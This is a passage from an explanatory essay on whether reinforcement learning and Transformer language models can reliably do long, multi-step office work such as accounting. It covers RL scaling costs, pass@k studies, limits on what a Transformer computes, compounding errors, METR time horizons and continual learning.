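Other changes to the training moved this plateau, so it is not a fixed limit. Doing one part of the calculation with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts and larger batches also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. This partly supports Greg Brockman's claim that better pretraining makes every later step easier, although the two models differ in design as well as size. The training also repeated the same roughly 53,000 mathematics problems several times, so a shortage of new problems may explain part of the plateau.

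Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much compute the gains require for leading models. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines were roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take a ten-thousandfold increase. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

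Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step with inference takes a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference, so matching the step that way would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

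The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computing power used for training only because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times what pretraining uses. Once the two are equal, as an xAI chart suggested they were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times what pretraining uses. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases added heavily to the total.

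Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but says the data are limited. OpenAI left the absolute amounts off its charts, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. The slopes also depend on the training method. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of a common alternative, though at a much smaller scale. The millionfold figure multiplies several rough estimates, so it is better evidence for a slowdown than for any particular number. As of September 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown in finished models, although better pretraining may have hidden one.

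### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%. The model has become far more reliable, but it could already solve the problem. To distinguish reliability from the ability to solve a problem at all, researchers use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It measures reliability when $k$ is 1 and comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all when $k$ is in the hundreds. For example, a model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

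In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models (those without reinforcement learning) caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. On AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could solve.

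Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The model had solved 25 of these without reinforcement learning, and for 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. They also found that teaching a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised its success at every $k$, which reinforcement learning had not done.

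If the result held in general, any limit on what pretraining can achieve would also apply to models trained further with reinforcement learning. But Yue and colleagues restricted their claim to current methods, and suggested that longer training or tasks with many rounds of interaction might do better.

Liu and others had tried longer training in ProRL (2025). According to Khatri and colleagues, around 2,000 training steps on a mix of reasoning tasks enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find solutions beyond its original abilities. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, then examined both claims with stricter statistics. Yang tested whether each of nine published models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, was reliably ahead of its base model at a small $k$ and reliably behind at a larger one. Only one model met both conditions, narrowly, and none did after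 a correction for the number of tests.

One problem was the limit on answer length. Untrained models ramble, so a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts and makes them look worse. With one model and the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

With the generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two small models did fall behind their base model. One, ProRL's, lost its lead somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. The small models' losses came from the 2 to 3% of problems on which training had locked the model into a single wrong answer. For example, the base model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, the solve rate on hard problems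 improved.

So this training can extend what a model does in practice while destroying a few of its abilities, which makes single comparisons hard to interpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success rate of Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. The author concludes that the training enables the model to solve essentially no new problems. But losing one problem on a 30-problem test would produce a drop of that size.

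Results are more favourable on tasks with several rounds of interaction. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a search agent on questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 test questions, the trained agent solved five that the original could not solve in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. They take this as proof of new ability, but the evidence is weak because differences of about that size evidently arise by chance. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the two models each solved three that the other missed.

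Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found the same advantage on four kinds of task and traced it to recovery from errors. When the trained and original models faced identical situations, the trained model chose the better next action in only 47% of cases on a programming task and 43% on a navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better in about two thirds of cases on both. From there it finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original. The advantage shrank or vanished when the model had only a few turns. Error recovery is useful for a reconciliation, which can be redone, but less so for a payment that can't be reversed.

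The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by strengthening steps that the model can already do. In a hypothetical ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time would complete the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, which is too rarely to be useful in practice. If training on shorter tasks raised its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would complete the whole task about 60% of the time.

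Reinforcement learning still needs something in the pretrained model to strengthen. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that treats the dispute as unresolved, cites a proof that a family of these methods makes no progress on a task if the model never produces a correct answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) likewise cites theory showing that the pretrained model must often already be able to produce the right kind of answer. Pretraining therefore provides what reinforcement learning builds on, but that doesn't make it a fixed limit.

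Employers care mostly about reliability. In the earlier reconciliation example, an attempt cost $20 and checking it cost about $39. An acceptable reconciliation therefore costs about $5,900 at a success rate of 1% and $119 at 50%. A model that improved this much would be far more valuable commercially, even if it had arguably learned nothing new.

### Which office work a program can check

A program can check whether a ledger balances, a tax calculation matches the known answer, or a spreadsheet formula gives the right total. It can't check whether a long-range tax plan was good advice, because that depends on what the client wants and on laws that may change. It also can't easily check whether an auditor interviewed the right people. As Transformer points out, models still struggle in open-ended situations where it is hard to tell which action deserves a reward.

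Training material is also easier to get for some kinds of work than for others. Triedman (2025), an investor in AI companies, notes in the talk *Where AI is superhuman* that developers can use programs to generate examples of code, mathematics and logic, while the reasoning of a lawyer or accountant on a complex case is much harder to obtain. People in these jobs rarely write down their assumptions or the judgments they make along the way.

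Developers can apply reinforcement learning to more office work by generating tasks from documents. For *KARL* (2026), the software company Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to answer questions by searching large document collections. One agent explored a collection and wrote questions whose answers the documents supported. A second agent removed any that duplicated test questions. Several copies of a solver then attempted each question, and Databricks discarded those that all or none of the copies got right, for the reason given above. To grade a long answer, it split a reference answer into separate facts and counted how many the model's answer contained.

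This makes a research report partly checkable. On biomedical reports, three rounds of such training raised the score of a specialised version of the model from 66 to 85 points. But a list of facts only covers what its writer thought of. A grader could reward an accountant's memo for including the filing deadline and the correct rate, but it could reward the memo for noticing that a supplier shares an address with the finance director only if the list's writer had already noticed this. The other option is to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, as OpenAI did for instruction tuning, but that rewards whatever people like.

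Much office work is uncheckable, but this would matter less if skill carried over to it from checkable work. *KARL* offers a limited test. Its main model trained on two search tasks, and its average score on them rose from 55.4 to 69.4. On four search tasks outside its training, the average rose from 51.2 to 53.7, a gain about a sixth as large. Scores improved on all four, including a set of only 57 questions about internal company notes, which is a fair imitation of office work. Skill carried over less reliably when the model trained on one task alone. The version trained on biomedical reports fell from 72.7 to 68.3 on questions about company accounts.

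Databricks does have evidence that its model gained ability. After three rounds of training, the specialised version did better in two attempts than the original did in 16. Of the questions that the original failed in all 16 attempts, another version solved 37% at least some of the time, although Databricks had left those questions out of the training. Some of that is luck, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a question will often fail every attempt in one set of 16 and succeed at least once in the next.

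But every one of these tasks involved searching documents and had a reference answer, so the gains carried over only from one kind of gradable search to another. Zhai and colleagues found no carry-over from search to mathematics. To show carry-over to work that can't be checked this way, researchers would have to ask professionals to judge the same model's advice before and after this training. Without such a test, we can only guess that a model trained on ten thousand reconciliations would become better at advising a client. The guess may be a good one, because both tasks involve checking figures and keeping track of assumptions, but developers who rely on it have very little published evidence for it.

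### What longer reasoning costs

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor. The training gave a modest boost when the length of reasoning was held fixed, and a much larger one by letting the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but using 30 times as many tokens makes every task cost roughly 30 times as much.

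The reconciliation example shows how extra inference compute can make a system more capable but too expensive to be worth buying. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times the inference compute raises success from 50% to 80%. If that raises the cost of an attempt from $20 to $200, an acceptable reconciliation costs about $299, compared with $157 for an accountant who does it by hand.

Epoch AI replies that the high cost is temporary, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Chips get cheaper, smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, and models learn to reason more concisely. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent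 to about fivefold a year. If costs fall by 5 to 10 times a year, the $200 attempt would cost $20 to $40 a year later, and the acceptable reconciliation would cost $74 to $99.

Reinforcement learning does not always make a model more expensive to use. The main *KARL* model cost less per question than the model it started from, because it had learned to search in fewer steps, and it scored over six points higher. These are a vendor's results on its own set of tests, but they are a clear exception to Ord's pattern. His argument is stronger for tasks that no model could do before, which often need more steps however well the model has been trained.

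The two positions are compatible because Ord describes the price of the newest capability and Epoch AI describes how quickly that price falls afterwards. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, a system that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in two to three years. The estimate might not hold for office work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere, so prices may fall more slowly for systems that have to handle the unpredictable work of an accounts department.

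## Work that takes many steps: what a Transformer can compute and how errors add up

At the end of each month, an accountant records the last invoices, reconciles the accounts, corrects entries and draws up statements. This can take hundreds of steps, many of which depend on earlier results. Critics of generative pretraining with Transformers have two reasons to doubt that it can handle such work. First, theorists have proved that a Transformer can do only a limited kind of calculation before it has to produce a token. Second, even if a model can do every step, a small risk of error at each one could make a long job almost certain to fail.

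### What one pass can compute

A Transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. A longer input therefore adds parallel work, but does not increase the number of operations the model can do one after another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem. They proved that one pass through a Transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0, assuming that the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve. A circuit is a network of gates, and a threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Fixed depth means that the longest path from the circuit's input to its output doesn't grow with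 the input. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some power of the input's length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$*, extended the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

TC0 includes adding long numbers, multiplying them and finding a median. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example of a problem that is probably outside TC0, which is tracking five balls through a series of swaps. Suppose the balls are in numbered boxes, and the contents of boxes 1 and 3 are swapped, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The ball that started in box 5 ends up in box 3, but if the same swaps happen in reverse order, it ends up in box 1. The order of the swaps matters, whereas a lamp with one switch is much easier to track because only the number of flips matters. For five or more balls, nobody knows a fixed-depth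 circuit that gets every list of swaps right at every length, and most theorists believe that none exists.

Merrill and colleagues show that tracking chess pieces from a list of moves, working out the values of variables in a computer program, and keeping track of who has what in a story all have the same structure. An office task with this structure might be tracking which subsidiary holds which of five leased vans after a long series of exchanges. A bank balance is easier to track because the order of deposits and withdrawals doesn't affect the total.

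The theorem's negative half rests on an unproven conjecture, that TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1, which includes the five-ball problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that researchers can't even rule out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length). The theorem is also about exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a Transformer solving such problems when the input is short enough.

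A Transformer may be able to follow quite a long sequence of swaps. It could follow 1,024 swaps in ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then combining the 512 results in pairs, and so on. A million swaps would take about 20 rounds. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, a survey of rival architectures, that the depth a Transformer needs for such tasks grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

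A Transformer may not learn this shortcut in training. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) used 10 million real chess games to test whether models could predict the exact position after a sequence of moves. It compared a Transformer with recurrent models, which update an internal state as they read. At about 3 million and 8 million parameters, the recurrent models did much better. That fits the theory, but GPT-3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these models, so the result may be weak evidence about the systems that companies use.

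Changing the architecture would not easily remove these limits either. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the Transformer will have similar limits. Parallel processing makes training on trillions of tokens affordable. State-space models such as Mamba are also confined to TC0, although some researchers had hoped they would be better at tracking changes. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network and a slightly modified state-space model could each learn the swap problem with one layer. They left open whether the modified model would work for large language models.

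### Writing the steps down

The 2022 proof covers a model that answers after one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that it doesn't apply when a model reads back its own output, as a language model does when it writes a chain of thought.

In the ball problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each swap. Working out the next arrangement then takes a fixed amount of work, because it depends only on the last arrangement and the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. A Transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates in about $T$ written steps. At each step it looks up the two inputs of the next gate, computes the gate's output and writes that down. Because each written result becomes an input to the next pass, the model can do one more operation in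 sequence with every token it writes.

Li and colleagues also trained small Transformers on the five-object problem. The models solved it well with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five answers. To check whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results but didn't let them read these results back. Those models did much worse.

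How much the steps help depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for slightly idealised Transformers and an input of $n$ tokens:

| Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Anything that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the five balls |
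| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A Transformer can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps, according to results that Kolaitis and Sengupta review. The TC0 limit therefore applies to a single pass, but not to a model that writes out its reasoning.

The written steps cost money, though, and some problems need many of them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for four problems: multiplication, finding a median, finding a path through a network, and parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention that looks at one position at a time, but an experiment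 gave a similar result. Small Transformers trained on parity could skip about two out of every three steps on strings of up to 500 digits, and failed when they had to skip more. Writing dots in place of the intermediate results helped much less than writing the results themselves.

Parity belongs to TC0, so in principle a Transformer can compute it in one pass. Trained Transformers still do poorly on long strings unless they write out the steps. Changing any single digit changes the answer, and training rarely finds weights that represent a function this sensitive. The existence of suitable weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a Transformer will learn a function.

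### What the theorems mean for office work

These results suggest that a Transformer should write out the intermediate steps of long calculations, not that it can't do an accountant's calculations. If a ledger has 10,000 entries and the model needs 20 tokens of notes on each, it has to write 200,000 tokens, which is slow and fairly expensive but possible. If the number of notes had to grow with the square of the number of entries, the model would need 100 million notes, and price would be the limit.

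A model with tools can instead write a short program and run it on the ledger. The program can track vans or balances through a million changes without the model generating any more tokens. The formal limits therefore matter most for the current route in the narrow sense and least for an agent that can use tools such as a spreadsheet.

The positive theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and they assume that the model makes no mistakes along the way. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe linking such results to real trained models as a central remaining challenge. The theory also takes the problem as given, so it doesn't cover whether a model will realise that it ought to check who holds the vans.

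### Failures on long puzzles

Before reasoning models appeared, experiments seemed to confirm the pessimistic reading. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones, and its success fell as the chain of dependent calculations got longer. The paper argued that models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen in training instead of learning a general procedure. The results fairly describe the models of 2023, but today a model that reasons at length or calls a calculator can do these multiplications, so the results are no longer evidence of a limit.

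*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made a similar case against reasoning models. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so adding disks makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to about zero by around ten. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure barely helped.

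Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the Apple researchers had mistaken a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning. The models had to list every move, and the solutions to the longest puzzles would not fit within the output limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models produced a correct one for 15 disks. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had counted the models' inability to solve it as a reasoning failure.

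The second objection is right, and those cases should not count. The first explains less than Lawsen claimed. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. But ten disks take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. Length also can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a Hanoi puzzle with 31 moves but failed a river crossing that needed 11. Hanoi is a common textbook exercise, and the harder versions of the river puzzle are rare, so familiarity may have mattered more than the number of steps.

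The models could write a program that solves the puzzle they couldn't solve by hand. This matters a lot for office work, because an employer doesn't care whether a model lists each move itself. But some long jobs can't be done by such a program because each step requires judgment, so the model has to complete the steps one by one.

### The argument that errors multiply

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that this is where language models must fail. Suppose each step has a probability $e$ of containing an error that ruins the result. If the risks are independent and no error is ever corrected, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

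$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time fails most 100-step jobs. LeCun concludes from this that models that generate one token at a time can't be made reliable over long outputs. But by the same arithmetic, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible job ten times as long, even though a test of single steps would show only a small improvement, from 99% to 99.9%.

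Most individual tokens are not steps in this sense. A model that writes "purchase" where the reference answer has "buy" has not made an error. Majumdar's formal version of the argument allows for this by counting an error only when the output moves too far from any acceptable meaning. His bound still falls exponentially with length, but it relies on the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

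That assumption is false for any person or model that checks its work. Suppose a model makes an error at 1% of steps, then finds and fixes 90% of its errors before going on. The effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Majumdar proves that a perfect checker which periodically corrects the output slows the decline in success as the number of steps grows, and argues that this works best where errors show up close to where they occur. This is true of computer code and of a ledger whose two sides have to balance. But a tax plan based on a misunderstanding of what the client wants might pass every local check.

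Errors are not independent either. The formula is too pessimistic if some jobs are easier than others. For example, if half of all jobs carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per step, the average risk is 1% per step, but the average success rate over 100 steps is 57%, because the easy jobs all succeed. If one error makes the next more likely, the formula is too optimistic.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the second kind of dependence. To measure execution separately from planning and knowledge, they gave models a list of words paired with numbers and told them which words to look up at each turn. The models only had to keep a running total. Large models kept the total correct for far more turns than small ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why,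 the researchers altered the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models made more mistakes after a record that contained more of them, apparently because they continued the pattern in the record.

Reasoning before each answer solved this problem, but using a larger model didn't. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one turn. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. This task is even more mechanical than bookkeeping, so we can't use these figures to estimate how long a model could keep a set of accounts. But they do show that not every Transformer that generates text becomes more likely to make errors after it has already made some.

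### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) returned to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, for one move at a time. Each call contained the procedure, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. It left out the older moves, so the model could not imitate mistakes in them.

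For every move, the system called the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were far too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs of confused reasoning. If each call is right with probability $p$, the calls are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

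$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

Suppose a single call is wrong 0.2% of the time. Without voting, the chance of getting every move right would be practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about 8 in a billion, and the chance of at least one mistake in the whole solution to about 0.8%. Voting this way takes a little over three calls per move. In the actual run, the system made no errors.

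This refutes the claim that a language model can't be part of a reliable million-step process, but the Tower of Hanoi is close to an ideal case. The researchers knew the right procedure and how to divide it into steps, and every step had one correct answer that the model could find from a short description. An accountant's monthly work isn't already divided up like this, and deciding what the steps are is a large part of the job.

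Voting also fails if the calls share a false premise. If that premise is that a client books freight under distribution, ten calls will probably agree on the wrong account. Voting removes random errors, which may not be the ones that matter most in an office.

### Measuring the length of tasks that models complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on long tasks more directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its time horizon metric, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

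METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It times skilled people on them, or estimates the time where it has no measurement. Models then attempt each task several times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon would be expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models often finish much sooner.

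In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR switched to a larger set of tasks. The first four figures below come from that paper's table, and the last two come from later measurements.

| Model | Release or evaluation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
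| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. On any of these figures, doublings have been getting quicker. This trend makes it hard to believe that a fixed error rate per step limits how long a task AI can complete, at least in software.

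METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too long for the model, and it has very few left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new set take a person more than eight hours, and METR had to estimate the human time for many of those. Passing or failing two or three of these long tasks might change a model's horizon by many hours. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra. It is therefore unknown whether the trend continues, speeds up or levels off beyond 16 hours.

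### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

A 50% horizon is not much use to a firm that needs tasks done correctly nearly every time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human task time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

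$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. Under this formula, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

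Ord's model is roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR measured in early 2025. Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. Opus had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the predicted 80% horizon is about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

A constant failure rate that gives 80% success on 27-minute tasks would give 50% success on 84-minute tasks. Opus 4.5's success rate didn't fall to 50% until tasks were more than three times that long. It failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a single constant rate could explain.

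The measurement is too imprecise to show whether the departure is real. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and at the lower end the ratio would be 0.25 again. If the departure is real, one natural explanation is that Opus 4.5 often recovers from its errors, so the risk doesn't keep accumulating. Another is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, as in the example of jobs with no risk and jobs with a 2% risk per step. The model would then succeed at some long tasks because they are easy for it and fail at some short ones because of some awkward feature. METR's fitted curve isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to examine the failures one by one.

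If the model recovers from errors, giving it more time and better checks should help with almost any task. If its failures are instead concentrated in certain kinds of task, an employer has to find out which kinds, and dividing the work into shorter pieces won't help much.

In either case, the 50% horizon can grow quickly while reliability improves slowly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50% horizon of only 2 hours 42 minutes, far below that of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer than Opus 4.5's. A firm that can check results cheaply might prefer Opus 4.5, because it can discard the failures, but a firm that can't would do better with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which fails less often on shorter work.

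Estimates become much more uncertain at higher success rates. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's type of curve through the two measured points gives about seven seconds. The seven-second figure is unreliable because the curve is a poor guide so far from its middle. But the two estimates differ so much that an accounts department can't use published horizons to determine how much work it could leave unchecked.

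Task length may also be a less general measure of difficulty than the METR results suggest. When researchers tested AI on commissioned freelance projects, success did not fall as human working time increased. METR's tasks also come with instructions and files that supply what the model needs, and the people METR timed usually had no history with the project. Two days of work in the middle of an accountant's year are different, because much of what she needs to know is what she learned from the same client months earlier.

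## Learning on the job after training has ended

An accountant who joins a firm spends her first months learning how it works. She finds out that one client books freight under marketing, that the warehouse always sends December's invoices late, and that the controller wants to hear about a discrepancy before it appears in a report. Nobody has written most of this down. Her colleagues could explain some of it if she asked, but they do other things well without being able to say how, such as judging how hard to push a client who is slow with receipts.

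A language model may know more about accounting on its first day than a newly hired accountant ever will, but after six months on the job its weights are the same. Most current AI systems don't have continual learning built in, as the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out. The usual comparison is with an employee's first six months. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asked when an AI video editor would learn his podcast, audience and taste as well in six months as a human editor does. He gave even odds that AI would learn this well in any white-collar job by 2032.

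### What a model can learn while its weights stay fixed

Developers could keep training a model while customers use it, but they have reasons not to. One copy of the weights normally serves many customers, so anything the model learned from one customer's ledger would reach all the others, perhaps including confidential figures. Developers would also have to retest the weights after every change. It is seldom clear from a conversation which answers were right. And training on a handful of new examples tends to damage what the model learned earlier.

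Any learning during use therefore has to happen in the context window. Suppose a request includes three old journal entries that record a client's freight under marketing. The model stores keys and values for those tokens and uses attention to draw on them when it writes the next entry, so it will probably follow the pattern. The keys and values are discarded when the conversation ends. Nothing moves from the context into the weights, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can't form new lasting memories.

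In-context learning can be quite good, but it is lost when the session ends. Patel sometimes writes essays with a model, one passage at a time. Its first few suggestions are bad, so he replaces them with his own paragraphs. After about four paragraphs, it starts to make suggestions he can use, but the next time he has to start again.

### Can anyone coach a model?

Patel argues that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He says users can't get a model to learn this way and can only rewrite its instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He thinks no set of notes would be good enough to teach someone to play. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for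 short text tasks, such as tidying transcripts and finding clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and still hired people.

The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing the saxophone is a physical skill that is hard to teach through written notes. The fact about freight and marketing, however, fits in one sentence. Office work involves both kinds of learning, so the strength of his argument depends on how much of what people learn in those six months someone could write down.

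When Patel wrote, AI systems handled even the part that can be written down poorly. Once a session filled the context window, the scaffold had the model summarize it. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's launch page, describes the same weakness, saying that a summary might leave out why a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search the older windows for anything the notes omit. OpenAI launched this as an optional experimental feature and planned to turn it on by default within weeks. The company gave no figures for how much the feature helps.

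Searchable notes solve much of the problem of lost lessons, but someone has to notice a lesson before anyone can record it, and an agent searches only if it has some reason to think a relevant note exists. An accountant who half remembers an argument about freight will check before she posts the entry, while an agent with no relevant note in view may post it to distribution without checking.

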